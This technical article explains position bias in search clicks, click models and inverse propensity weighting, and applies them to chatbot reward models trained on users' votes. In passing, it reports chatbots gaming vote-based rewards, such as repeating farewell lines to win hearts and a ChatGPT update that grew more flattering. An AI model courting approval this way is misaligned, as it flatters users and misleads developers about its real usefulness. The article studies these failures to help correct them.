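# Position bias, inverse propensity weighting and reward models trained on chatbot users' votes

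## Clicks, votes and the reward models trained on them

Position bias is the tendency of an item to receive more feedback because of where it appears, regardless of its quality. The term comes from research on search engines. Suppose two web pages about repairing a bicycle chain are equally good, but a search engine lists one first and the other eighth. Most people start at the top and many never reach the eighth result, so the one listed first gets far more clicks. An engine that learns from those clicks will score that page higher and keep it at the top, where it will continue to get more clicks.

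Something similar happens with chatbots, many of which put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or a menu of emoji beside each response. Say a user asks a chatbot about the same broken chain. The chatbot asks what kind of bicycle it is, explains the repair, then wishes the user a good ride. The opening question may have been the most useful thing it wrote, since the repair advice depended on the answer, but few people give a question a thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta develops its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports this pattern in live traffic. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on early clarifying responses and typically gave it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common. Models that Meta trained to predict the thumbs-up came to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions.

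Votes also depend on who reads the response, since habitual voters will give the same response more votes than people who never noticed the buttons. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. Of the 78 respondents who said they had not given feedback through the interface, about a third did not know the option existed, which was the most common reason. The sample was young, mostly male and partly drawn from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users at large.

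Statisticians have long corrected distortions of this sort with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each recorded judgement by one divided by the probability of recording it, so that rarely recorded cases count for more. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, showed how to train a search engine on clicks weighted this way. It is much less clear whether the same method works for the votes used to train chatbots.

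### Why developers learn from logs

Logged feedback is a running system's record of what it displayed and how users reacted. Much of its appeal is its low price. Developers usually pay people to compare chatbot responses, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Votes cost almost nothing by comparison, and they come from people using the product for their own purposes.

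Search engine companies have the same incentive. Joachims and colleagues note that a large web search company can afford expert judges, but that experts can't be used to judge searches of one person's private files. Experts also have to guess what the searcher was looking for, while the searcher already knows.

Users react to few of a chatbot's messages, but a chatbot with heavy traffic still collects many reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, a hundred million messages yield a hundred thousand hearts.

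Nobody designed the sample of clicks or votes. What users saw depended on the logging policy, which is the system in use at the time. For clicks this is the ranker, and for votes it is the deployed chatbot. Users also chose whether to react. A bigger log corrects neither source of bias, because ten times as many clicks only give a more precise estimate of the same skewed quantity.

### From votes to a reward model

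A reward model takes in a conversation and a candidate response and outputs a single number, a score that developers use to train a chatbot. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that produces the score. The formula for training the reward model depends on whether users judged one response at a time or chose between two.

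Take single votes to begin with. Write x for the conversation so far, y for the response and u(x, y) for the score. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any score into a probability: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a score of −2 about 0.12. The model's prediction is then

P(positive vote | x, y) = σ(u(x, y))

and training adjusts the model to make the following loss small, averaged over the log:

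loss = −[ s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

The label s is 1 if the response received the positive vote and 0 if not. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the outcome that occurred. With enough data, the prediction gets close to the rate at which responses of that kind receive the positive vote.

Han and colleagues trained such a model on hearts, using a million examples in which they raised the share of hearted responses to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But readers leave a heart only if they like the response and bother to react, and the model learns only the combined rate. For example, two responses might each please 60% of readers, one at the end of a chat and the other in the middle. If 5% of pleased readers leave a heart at the end but only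 1% do in the middle, the heart rates will be 3% and 0.6%. An accurate model will then rate the closing response five times as likely to earn a heart, though readers liked the two equally.

When users choose between two responses, A and B, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability of a preference depends on the gap between the scores:

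P(A preferred to B | x) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The loss for a recorded choice is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, point out, only differences in score are identifiable here, meaning that unlimited data would narrow each of them down to a single value. No amount of data can do that for the overall level of the scores, because adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing until there is another response to the same prompt to compare it with.

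Neither formula has a term for the chance that a user gives feedback. In the single-vote formula, a delighted user who never votes contributes 0, the same as an annoyed one. The Bradley-Terry formula leaves out users who saw two responses and declined to choose.

### From a reward model to a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of the next step. The developer presents the chatbot with a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with the reward signals, and updates it so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. This is reinforcement learning. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the developer looks for the chatbot π that maximises, on average over prompts,

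(average of r(x, y) over the responses π writes) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the new chatbot for moving away from a reference version, usually the chatbot before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new chatbot's distribution of responses has moved from the reference version's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a chatbot trained only to maximize the score will learn to give responses that the reward model overrates.

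Rejection sampling is a gentler way to use the scores. Developers generate several responses to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring one if it is good enough, and train the chatbot to imitate it. Meta ended up using its thumbs-up predictor only in rejection sampling, as one of several scores for ranking candidates. Nie and colleagues judged the predictor too easy to exploit as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

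Skewed votes can be a bigger problem for a chatbot than skewed clicks are for a search engine, because the chatbot can write new text to attract votes, while the search engine can only reorder pages that other people wrote. When Han and colleagues gave the hearts users were predicted to give a larger weight in training, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, hearts in a live test rose by 28%. They also found that optimizing too hard for this score produced a chatbot that repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become noticeably more flattering. The update included several other changes, so the votes were not the only possible cause, but the company thought they had probably amplified the shift.

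### Propensity in a postal survey

A postal survey gives a simple example of the weighting. A town council posts a form to 1,000 residents, half of them retired and half employed, asking whether they like the library's new opening hours. Among the retired, 400 of 500 like the hours; among the employed, 200 of 500 do. True support is therefore 60%, though the council does not know it.

Retired people have more time for forms. Half of them reply, against one in ten of the employed, and within each group people reply at the same rate whatever they think of the hours. The council gets back 250 forms from retired residents, 200 of them in favour, and 50 from employed residents, 20 of them in favour. It can count the forms as they come, or it can divide each favourable reply by its group's chance of replying:

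Unweighted: (200 + 20) ÷ (250 + 50) = 220 ÷ 300 ≈ 73%

Weighted: (200 ÷ 0.5 + 20 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = (400 + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 60%

Each reply from a retired resident now counts for two people and each reply from an employed resident for ten, which corrects the estimate.

The chance of replying, 0.5 or 0.1, is the propensity, which is the probability that a judgement is recorded. For clicks, it is the probability of examination, the unseen event that a user looks at a result. For chatbots, it is the voting propensity, the probability that a user who received a response votes on it. The judgement itself exists whether or not it is recorded. For a search result, it is relevance, the probability that a user who examines the result finds it worth clicking. For a chatbot response, it is the verdict, meaning what the user thinks of the response.

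The council's sum worked because every resident had some chance of replying, and that chance depended only on which group the resident belonged to, which the council could see. If no employed resident had ever returned a form, there would have been nothing to multiply by ten. Joachims and colleagues require the same of clicks. Every relevant result must have a propensity above zero, and propensities may depend only on observable information.

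The second requirement is the one that fails easily. Suppose that employed residents who dislike the hours are more likely to reply: 10 of the 200 who like them return the form, as do 40 of the 300 who dislike them. The council again receives 50 forms from this group, a reply rate of one in ten, and again multiplies by ten. Its estimate is now (400 + 100) ÷ 1,000, or 50%, which is wrong. But the same forms could have come from a town where only 100 employed residents liked the hours and everyone in the group replied at the same rate. In that town 50% would be correct, and the council cannot tell from the forms which town it is in.

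The equivalent for chatbots is verdict-dependent voting, in which satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at different rates. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Logs of hearts or copied responses contain even less information because these signals are one-sided. They can only be positive, and their absence is ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a response but chooses not to copy it, and adds that some responses are more likely than others to draw an action.

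### What could play the part of position

Search doesn't have the council's problem, because a page's position changes the chance of feedback without changing the judgement. If a page moves from eighth place to first and its clicks quadruple, the extra clicks measure attention, because more people are looking at the same page.

An experiment at the travel site Expedia, in which some visitors saw hotels in random order, supports this idea. *The Power of Rankings*, which analysed the data, found that a hotel's place in the list affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked.

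Correcting votes in the same way requires something that changes a user's chance of voting without changing the verdict, if such a thing exists. The timing of a response can't serve as the counterpart of rank, even though votes bunch at the end of conversations, because a conversation can't be shuffled the way Expedia could shuffle its hotels. A farewell moved to the opening turn is a different response, and a reader would rightly think less of it. Users' habits are more promising, since a developer can see who votes often and weight accordingly, as the council weighted by employment. But daily users may also like the chatbot more than occasional ones do, and an enthusiast and a sceptic with the same history of use may still vote at different rates. A change to the interface comes closest to moving a page up the list. If a company asks a random tenth of its users to rate the response they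 have just read, those users become more likely to vote, but the response is the same one they would have seen anyway.

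## How click models separate attention from relevance

A search engine's click log records which results people clicked, but not which ones they read. A searcher who didn't click the third result may have read it and thought poorly of it, or may never have got that far. Click models estimate this missing information by describing how examination and relevance together produce clicks. They draw on experiments that tracked where people look and what they click when the order of results changes.

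### Where searchers look and where they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions using Google, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York, while a camera tracked their eye movements. The camera gave usable data for 29 of the students. The researchers counted pauses in eye movement of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds, because people take in most information during such pauses.

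Students looked at the first two results almost equally often, and at the third and later ones less. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where the visible part of the page usually ended. Students who scrolled past that point looked at the remaining results at fairly even rates, so screen layout mattered as well as rank. The first result drew far more clicks than the second, although students looked at both. Google usually puts the better result first, which could explain some of the gap, but the researchers also found trust bias, a tendency to click whatever the engine ranks highest.

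To separate the effect of position from that of quality, the researchers changed the order of the results in a second round with 22 students. A proxy server between the browser and Google kept the original order for some students, swapped the top two results for others and reversed the whole list for the rest. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports random assignment to these conditions. None of the students suspected anything. According to Stanford course notes on the experiment, Google's tenth result got a click only a few percent of the time in its usual place, but more than 10% of the time when the reversal put it first.

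The students still used their own judgement. When the list was reversed, they looked further down for a good result and more often clicked nothing. The average rank of a click went from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Only 16 students in this round produced usable eye data, all from one university, so the exact figures may not hold for other searchers.

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (2008), Craswell, Taylor and colleagues ran a much larger trial, altering a major search engine's rankings to see how clicks changed. They compared four explanations of position bias and a logistic regression. Two simple explanations fitted badly: that some users click the top result whatever it is, and that attention just fades with each rank. The best explanation for the early ranks was that users read down from the top and leave as soon as they see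 a worthwhile result.

### Attention times relevance

The usual starting point for a click model is the examination hypothesis: users click a result only if they examine it and find it relevant. The position-based model adds that the chance of examination depends on rank and nothing else. Write θ_k for the chance that a user examines rank k, and γ_d for the relevance of result d. A user either looks at the result or doesn't, so

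P(click) = θ_k × P(click if the user looks) + (1 − θ_k) × P(click if the user does not look)

Nobody clicks a result without looking at it, so the second part is zero. If the user does look, the chance of a click is just the result's relevance, which leaves

P(click) = θ_k × γ_d

The relevance that a click model estimates is the searcher's judgement of the listing. The searcher sees a title and a few lines of text before clicking, and the page itself may turn out better or worse than they suggest.

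Suppose users examine rank 1 with probability 0.9 and rank 3 with probability 0.3. Result A has a relevance of 0.4 and stands at rank 1. Result B has a relevance of 0.6 and stands at rank 3. Their click rates are

A: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

B: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

An engine that ranks by raw clicks will keep A above B because A gets twice as many clicks, even though B appeals to a larger share of the people who read it. If the engine swaps them, B's click rate rises to 0.54 and A's falls to 0.12.

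Either page gets three times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 3, because position appears only in θ and relevance only in γ. Moving a page changes how many people read it by a factor that doesn't depend on the page, so a developer who learns that factor from some pages can apply it to the others. Once the examination probabilities are known, dividing each page's click probability by its examination probability gives its relevance, which is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 for one page and 0.18/0.3 = 0.6 for the other. If searchers also judged a page more favorably because it came first, this division would leave some of the bias in place.

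In their 2016 work on learning from clicks, Joachims and colleagues used θ_k as the propensity of a click at rank k. *Generalized Position-Based Model*, a paper from Amazon, lists the model as one of the two most widely adopted click models for estimating from old logs how well a new ranking would do. Because the model is simple, its estimates don't vary too much from sample to sample, but they may be heavily biased if users don't behave as it assumes.

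### What the results above have to do with it

The position-based model's main weakness is that it gives the result at rank 3 the same chance of being examined regardless of which results are at ranks 1 and 2. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, give the example of two equally relevant results, where the user clicks the top one, is satisfied and leaves. The other result gets no click, partly because it is ranked lower and partly because the first result satisfied the user.

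In the cascade model, users start at the top and read one result at a time. They click the first one they find relevant and never come back. If γ_k now stands for the relevance of whichever result is at rank k, then

P(click at rank k) = γ_k × (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_(k−1))

Everything after γ_k is the chance that the user rejected all the results above, and so reached rank k at all.

In this example, a third result, C, sits at rank 2 between A and B and has a relevance of 0.5. Everyone examines A, and 40% click it and leave. Half of the others click C and leave, so 30% of users examine B, and its click rate is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, as before. If a poor page with a relevance of 0.1 replaces C, 54% of users reach B and its click rate rises to 0.32, though neither B nor its rank has changed. A developer who still assumed that 30% of users examine rank 3 would divide 0.32 by 0.3 and get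 a relevance above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The cascade model is too strict in other ways. It assumes that users click at most once per search and that anyone who clicks nothing has read every result. The eye-tracking data also contradict it. Before clicking the first result, students had looked at the second 57% of the time. Students who clicked the third result had looked at the first only 74% of the time. The tracker missed some glances, but when students clicked the first result, it registered a look at that result 91% of the time, so missed glances probably don't explain the whole gap between 74% and 100%.

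The user browsing model allows several clicks. As Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, describe it, this model extends the position-based one by making examination depend on the rank of the user's last click as well as the rank of the result:

P(click at rank k, given a last click at rank j) = θ_(k,j) × γ_k

Here j is 0 if the user has not clicked yet. A list of ten results needs 55 of these examination probabilities, compared with ten in the position-based model. The extra probabilities let the model represent people who resume reading after the last result they clicked. Someone who has just returned from the fourth result will probably look at the fifth, while someone whose last click was at rank 1 may have stopped before reaching it. But a click has the same effect in this model whether the page was perfect or useless.

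Using past clicks to infer attention can also confuse attention with relevance. Someone who clicks one advertisement for running shoes is more likely to be shopping, and may therefore find the next advertisement more relevant too. *User browsing models* (2010) found evidence that, in sponsored search results, a substantial part of the variation in click rates with earlier clicks came from relevance to that particular search. A model that attributed all of this variation to examination would overstate how much an earlier click changes attention.

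Chapelle and Zhang's own model is a dynamic Bayesian network, meaning a chain of linked probabilities with one step for each rank. It separates being attracted by a listing from being satisfied by the page. A user who examines the result at rank k clicks it with probability γ_k. After clicking, the user is satisfied with probability s_k and stops searching. A user who is not satisfied, whether or not they clicked, goes on to the next result with probability λ and otherwise gives up. If e_k is the chance of examining rank k, then

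e_1 = 1

e_(k+1) = e_k × λ × (1 − γ_k × s_k)

P(click at rank k) = e_k × γ_k

The network reduces to the cascade model when λ and every s_k equal 1. The two models differ when a listing is misleading. If the top result has a tempting title but a useless page, so that γ is 0.8 and s is 0.1, only 8% of users leave satisfied. With λ at 0.9, 0.9 × 0.92, or about 83%, go on to examine the second result, compared with only 20% in the cascade model. The network can also represent someone who clicks nothing and gives up halfway down, which the cascade model cannot.

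In all these models, the click rate is the product of examination and relevance, but the models differ in what determines examination. In the cascade and dynamic Bayesian network models, whether users reach a result depends on the relevance of the results above it. The result's own relevance never affects whether they examine it, because they can't judge it until they have looked. Examination can therefore depend on much more than rank and still be separated from the result's relevance.

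### Predicting clicks at a rank the page did not hold

To compare the models, Chapelle and Zhang used 58 million sessions (a session is one user's activity on one query) from the British market of a commercial search engine. They picked pages that had appeared both at rank 1 and lower down, set aside every session with the page at rank 1, and fitted each model to the remaining sessions. They then used each model to predict how often people would click the page at rank 1, and checked the predictions against the sessions they had set aside. This is a good test of whether a model has separated attention from relevance, because the prediction has to hold when the page's rank changes.

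The dynamic Bayesian network made the smallest errors. It did best with λ at 0.9, which means an unsatisfied user continues to the next result nine times out of ten. The cascade model could use only sessions with exactly one click, but it still beat the position-based model and roughly matched a logistic model, which adds a score for the page to a score for the position.

One of the largest errors came from searches for "myspace". British users normally saw uk.myspace.com first and www.myspace.com second, but the order sometimes changed. Users clicked the www address 97% of the time at rank 1 and 11% at rank 2, a ninefold difference, compared with about twofold for a typical page. The logistic model predicted a click rate of 21% at rank 1, while the dynamic Bayesian network predicted 95%, because it could account for the excellent page above the www address at rank 2, which had left most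 users with no reason to look further. This also explains why the position models got worse for pages with very large numbers of sessions. Many of those sessions came from people looking for a particular site, which was usually at the top.

Chapelle and Zhang then used the estimated relevance to rank pages, and compared the top five with the judgements of paid editors. On a standard score where 1 is a perfect ranking, the dynamic Bayesian network reached 0.748, the cascade model 0.730 and the logistic model 0.705. A conventional ranking function that used hundreds of other signals scored 0.795. Ranking by γ alone, without the estimate of satisfaction, lowered the network's score only to 0.744, which was not a statistically significant difference. So distinguishing an attractive listing from a satisfying page added little to the ranking, at least in this version of the model.

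Some of the remaining gap comes from what people choose to click on. When Chapelle and Zhang compared pairs of pages, the editors and the model disagreed about which page was better in 20% of the pairs. For the query "adobe", the company's home page seemed the most relevant result, but most users clicked the link for Acrobat Reader. In searches for travel insurance, users favoured well-known insurers over small specialists. Removing position bias would not settle these disagreements, since users would prefer the same results at any rank.

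The assumption that users read results from top to bottom is also only an approximation. Chapelle and Zhang discarded the roughly 3% of sessions in which users clicked out of order, for example on the fourth result and then on the second, because their model gives these sessions zero probability. Govindaraj, Wang and Vishwanathan (2014) found in another commercial engine's logs that this assumption is especially unreliable for sponsored results.

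### The two-tower model

A separate γ for each query-page pair is hard to estimate unless people repeat their searches. In the first round of the Cornell experiment, 70% of queries occurred only once, even though all the students were answering the same ten questions. Companies therefore often predict relevance from features of the query and the page, so what the model learns from one search carries over to others.

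The common way to do this while allowing for position is the additive two-tower model, which Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse in detail. It has the form

P(click) = σ(θ_k + r(x))

where x is the set of features and σ is the sigmoid function. One neural network, the relevance tower, computes the score r(x). The other, the bias tower, computes θ_k, which here is a score that can take any value, not a probability. The bias tower can also take in other circumstances of the display, such as the type of device or the height of a result on the screen. Developers train both towers together to predict clicks. When the engine ranks results for a new search, it uses only the relevance tower. YouTube has used two-tower models for recommending videos, and Airbnb and Yandex have used them for search.

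The formula is the one for a reward model trained on single votes, plus a term for position. If results at rank 1 get more clicks than their features would predict, training can raise the score for rank 1 without changing the relevance scores. This works only if the log shows similar results at different ranks. Otherwise, the data can't determine how much of the click rate is due to position and how much to relevance.

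Adding scores inside a sigmoid differs slightly from multiplying probabilities. With the sum, a change of rank multiplies the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) by a fixed factor. When clicks are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the two forms almost agree, but for A and B they differ noticeably. Moving A from rank 3 to rank 1 raises its click rate from 0.12 to 0.36, which multiplies its odds by about 4.1. Applying the same factor to B, whose rate at rank 3 is 0.18, gives a prediction of 0.48 at rank 1, where the position-based model gives 0.54. Both forms put B ahead of A, but if the product describes users' behavior correctly, the sum will get some click rates wrong.

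The two-tower model has the same problem with "myspace" as Chapelle and Zhang's logistic model, which has the same additive form but uses a separate number for each page instead of a relevance tower. Unless the bias tower takes in the surrounding results, it gives second place the same bias whether the answer above is perfect or poor. Some researchers have therefore added them to the bias tower. Another remedy is to put neural networks into the older models of how users read down a page. Hager and colleagues used their CLAX software to fit such models to more than a billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu in about two hours on a single graphics processor. They found that the more elaborate models could rank results better than two-tower models.

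## How inverse propensity weighting corrects the training loss

A developer who knows how often users examine each rank can use those figures to weight each click in training. Joachims and colleagues take only these figures from a click model. They don't use the model to work out an average relevance for each page, so their method works even when nobody repeats a search.

### Dividing clicks by the chance of examination

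The simplest version is a pointwise loss, which judges each result separately, like the single-vote loss for reward models. Write p for the model's prediction of a result's relevance. The positive loss, L_pos = −log p, applies to users who find the result worth clicking, and the negative loss, L_neg = −log(1 − p), applies to everyone else. If developers could see every user's judgement, the average loss would be

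loss wanted = γ · L_pos + (1 − γ) · L_neg

The log records only clicks. Let c be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Users click a result at rank k with probability θ_k γ, so a developer who treats clicks as judgements gets, on average,

loss from clicks = θ_k γ · L_pos + (1 − θ_k γ) · L_neg

A model that minimizes this loss predicts θ_k γ instead of γ. Result B from the earlier example has a relevance of 0.6 and is at rank 3, which 30% of users examine, so the model learns a value of 0.18. Another 42% of users would have liked B but never looked at it, and the loss treats them as having rejected it.

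The correction replaces c with c/θ_k:

corrected loss = (c/θ_k) · L_pos + (1 − c/θ_k) · L_neg

The new quantity equals 1/θ_k when the user clicks, which happens with probability θ_k γ, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore

θ_k γ × (1/θ_k) = γ

The examination probability cancels, so the average corrected loss equals the loss the developer wanted. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) proves this for recommender systems, where θ is the chance that a user has come across an item.

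Suppose A and B have each appeared on 1,000 results pages. A's 360 clicks at rank 1 become 360/0.9 = 400, and B's 180 clicks at rank 3 become 180/0.3 = 600. These are the clicks each result would have received if everyone had examined it.

A click at rank 3 gives the negative loss a weight of 1 − 1/0.3, or about −2.33. The 820 users who didn't click B add a total weight of 820 to the negative loss, and the 180 clicks subtract 420, leaving 400. This is the number of users in 1,000 who would have rejected B if they had all looked at it. The negative weights thus cancel the rejections that the loss wrongly attributes to people who never saw the result. They can cause problems when data are scarce, however. If a result has been shown only once, at rank 3, and was clicked, the model can reduce the loss without limit by moving p towards 1.

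Saito and colleagues tested a version of this loss on ratings from a Yahoo music service, where the test ratings covered randomly selected songs. They counted ratings of four or more as positive and estimated each song's propensity from its popularity. For the top five recommendations, their model scored 20% higher than an earlier method that gave more weight to songs users had probably come across. It did slightly worse than that method when recommending a single song from the less popular half of the catalogue. They thought their rough propensity estimates might be the reason.

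The cancellation works only if the developer uses the correct θ_k. A developer who wrongly believed that 20% of users examine rank 3 would estimate B's relevance at 0.9. The derivation also multiplies θ_k by γ, which assumes that users who would like a result are no more likely to examine it than users who wouldn't.

The requirement that θ_k be above zero can fail too. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) point out that many systems show only a short list, so some relevant results have no chance of a click. One remedy is to vary the list. If a page appears at rank 3 in a random tenth of searches and is absent from the rest, its overall propensity is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is small but usable. Ovaisi and colleagues instead adapt a method economists use to study wages when they have data only on people with jobs. The adapted method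 uses a result's features to estimate how likely the system is to show it, and takes this into account when predicting relevance. They found this more accurate than position-based weighting, especially when position bias was moderate or absent.

### Scoring a ranking from clicked results alone

Joachims and colleagues avoid the negative weights by measuring whole rankings. Their loss is the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, so lower is better. Irrelevant results add nothing to this sum, and so the developer never has to decide whether a missing click means that the user disliked the result or didn't see it. The estimate for a new ranking is

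estimated loss = sum over clicked results of (rank in the new ranking ÷ θ_k)

where k is the rank at which the user clicked the result. The same cancellation applies, since each relevant result enters the sum with probability θ_k and then counts 1/θ_k times.

For the 2,000 views of A and B, the estimated losses are:

| New ranking | Raw clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B third | 360 × 1 + 180 × 3 = 900 | 400 × 1 + 600 × 3 = 2,200 |
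| B first, A third | 360 × 3 + 180 × 1 = 1,260 | 400 × 3 + 600 × 1 = 1,800 |

Raw clicks favour keeping A on top, while weighted clicks favour moving B up.

This loss is hard to minimize directly because ranks change in whole steps. Propensity SVM-Rank, the training method that Joachims and colleagues built, uses a smoother substitute. It scores each result with a weighted sum of the result's features, then compares every clicked result with all the other candidates for that search. If the clicked result's score isn't at least one point higher than another candidate's, the method adds the shortfall to the loss. The total shortfall for a click is never less than the number of candidates ranked above the clicked result, so reducing it tends to move that result up. The method then multiplies each click's total by 1/θ_k. If every θ_k is set to 1, it becomes an ordinary ranking method that ignores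 position bias.

### The cost of large weights

Weighting gives the right answer on average, but it makes estimates from a limited log less precise. The variance of c/θ_k for one view follows from its two possible values:

variance per view = γ/θ_k − γ² = γ × (1/θ_k − γ)

For B, this variance is 0.6 × (1/0.3 − 0.6) = 1.64. If every user examined B, it would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The developer therefore needs almost seven times as many views to estimate B's relevance equally well. At a rank that only 1% of users examine, the variance for the same result would be about 60, and one accidental click would count as a hundred clicks.

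Clipping reduces the variance by setting a floor τ under the propensities, so the weight becomes 1/max(θ_k, τ). With a floor of 0.4, the variance falls from 1.64 to 0.92 and B's estimated relevance falls from 0.6 to 0.18/0.4 = 0.45, which is too low but still above A's 0.4. With a floor of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.59, but B's estimate falls to 0.36 and A ranks first again. Clipping underestimates the relevance of results that users seldom examine, which are the ones the weighting is supposed to help. Developers can lower the floor as the log grows, because more data also reduces the variance of the estimate.

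Self-normalisation divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights instead of the number of views. In the ranking example, the clicks' weights add up to 1,000, so the estimated loss becomes an average rank: 2.2 with A on top and 1.8 with B on top. If the log contains unusually many clicks from low ranks, the top and bottom of the fraction both rise, so the estimate moves less than a plain sum would. The average also can't fall outside the range of ranks in the data. But the estimate is slightly biased in small samples. With only one click, the weight cancels out and corrects nothing. Saito and colleagues used self-normalised weights to choose their models' settings.

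Doubly robust estimation starts from a guess. A developer trains a model to predict relevance, then uses weighted clicks only to correct its mistakes. If g is the predicted relevance, then

estimate = g + average of (c − θ_k g)/θ_k

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for B. At that value, B should get 150 clicks in 1,000 views, but it gets 180. Weighting turns the 30 extra clicks into 30/0.3 = 100, or 0.1 per view, which raises the prediction to 0.6.

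Here the guess made no difference, because B was always at rank 3 and g cancels out of the formula. It does help when the developer clips the propensities. With a floor of 0.5, plain weighting gave B 0.36, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.5 + 0.03/0.5 = 0.56, which puts B back ahead of A. Both estimates for B have a variance of 0.59. The guess also helps when a result's rank varies, because it accounts for some of the variation in clicks that this causes, and when a result has never appeared, because the estimate then falls back on the guess.

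Doubly robust estimation offers less protection with clicks than in most fields, where an estimate is right if either the propensities or the predictions are right. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) explains that the usual method needs to know who received a treatment. Here the treatment is examining a result, which a click log doesn't record. The method above uses the average examination at each rank instead, so it still needs correct values for how rank affects clicks. Good predictions can make up only for clipping or for a wrong record of how often the engine placed a result at each rank.

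Doubly robust estimation can still need far less data than weighting alone. Oosterhuis simulated clicks on three public search datasets. When users saw only five results, doubly robust estimation produced better rankings from a million searches than weighting alone did from a billion. When users could see the whole list, weighting alone caught up after about ten million searches. With 10,000 searches or fewer, the doubly robust method sometimes did badly because its predictions were poor. In another test, Oosterhuis deliberately ignored all differences in user behavior among the top five ranks. Ranking quality fell sharply with both methods, although the doubly robust one stayed ahead.

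### Tests with simulated and real clicks

Joachims and colleagues first tested their method on simulated clicks, using Yahoo search data in which human judges had rated the results. They trained a basic ranker on 1% of the ratings to stand in for the existing search engine. Simulated users examined each of its results with probability 1/rank, so they looked at the tenth result 10% of the time. Of the results they examined, they clicked every relevant one and 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of all clicks went to irrelevant results.

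As the number of clicks grew, Propensity SVM-Rank approached the quality of a ranker trained on all the human ratings. The unweighted version hardly improved with more data, because its errors came mostly from bias. It ranked better than Propensity SVM-Rank when clicks were scarce and large weights made the latter erratic, though clipping the weights reduced this problem. The researchers also made the simulated users more careless, until about 60% of clicks went to irrelevant results, and the advantage of weighting grew.

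They then tested the method with wrong propensities. Assuming that attention falls off more slowly down the ranking than it does was fairly harmless, and the results were still much better than with no correction. Assuming that it falls off faster could do harm, because clicks at low ranks then received too much weight. When a small propensity is uncertain, it is therefore safer to guess high. Ignoring position bias is an extreme case of guessing high, since it assumes that users examine everything.

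These simulated users behaved exactly as the position-based model says, so the simulations could not show whether real people do. To study real users, the researchers collected 21 days of clicks on a live search engine for scientific articles. They estimated propensities in a separate experiment that moved results between ranks, and trained one ranker with weights and one without. They compared rankers by interleaving, which mixes two rankers' results into one list and compares how many clicks each ranker's results get. The weighted ranker beat the engine's hand-tuned one on 87 searches, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against the unweighted ranker, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences were statistically significant. The weights therefore helped even with only about 7,000 clicks and a very simple model of attention. But the trial covered only one specialist engine and couldn't measure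 how close its estimates came to true relevance.

### When users click because they trust the ranking

Inverse propensity weighting compensates for clicks that are missing because users didn't look at a result. It cannot remove the unwarranted clicks caused by trust bias, which leads users to click high-ranked results that they would reject lower down.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model in which relevance means what a user would think of a result regardless of its rank. A user who examines rank k clicks a relevant result with probability e_k and an irrelevant one with probability f_k. The chance of a click is then

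P(click) = θ_k × [e_k γ + f_k (1 − γ)] = α_k γ + β_k

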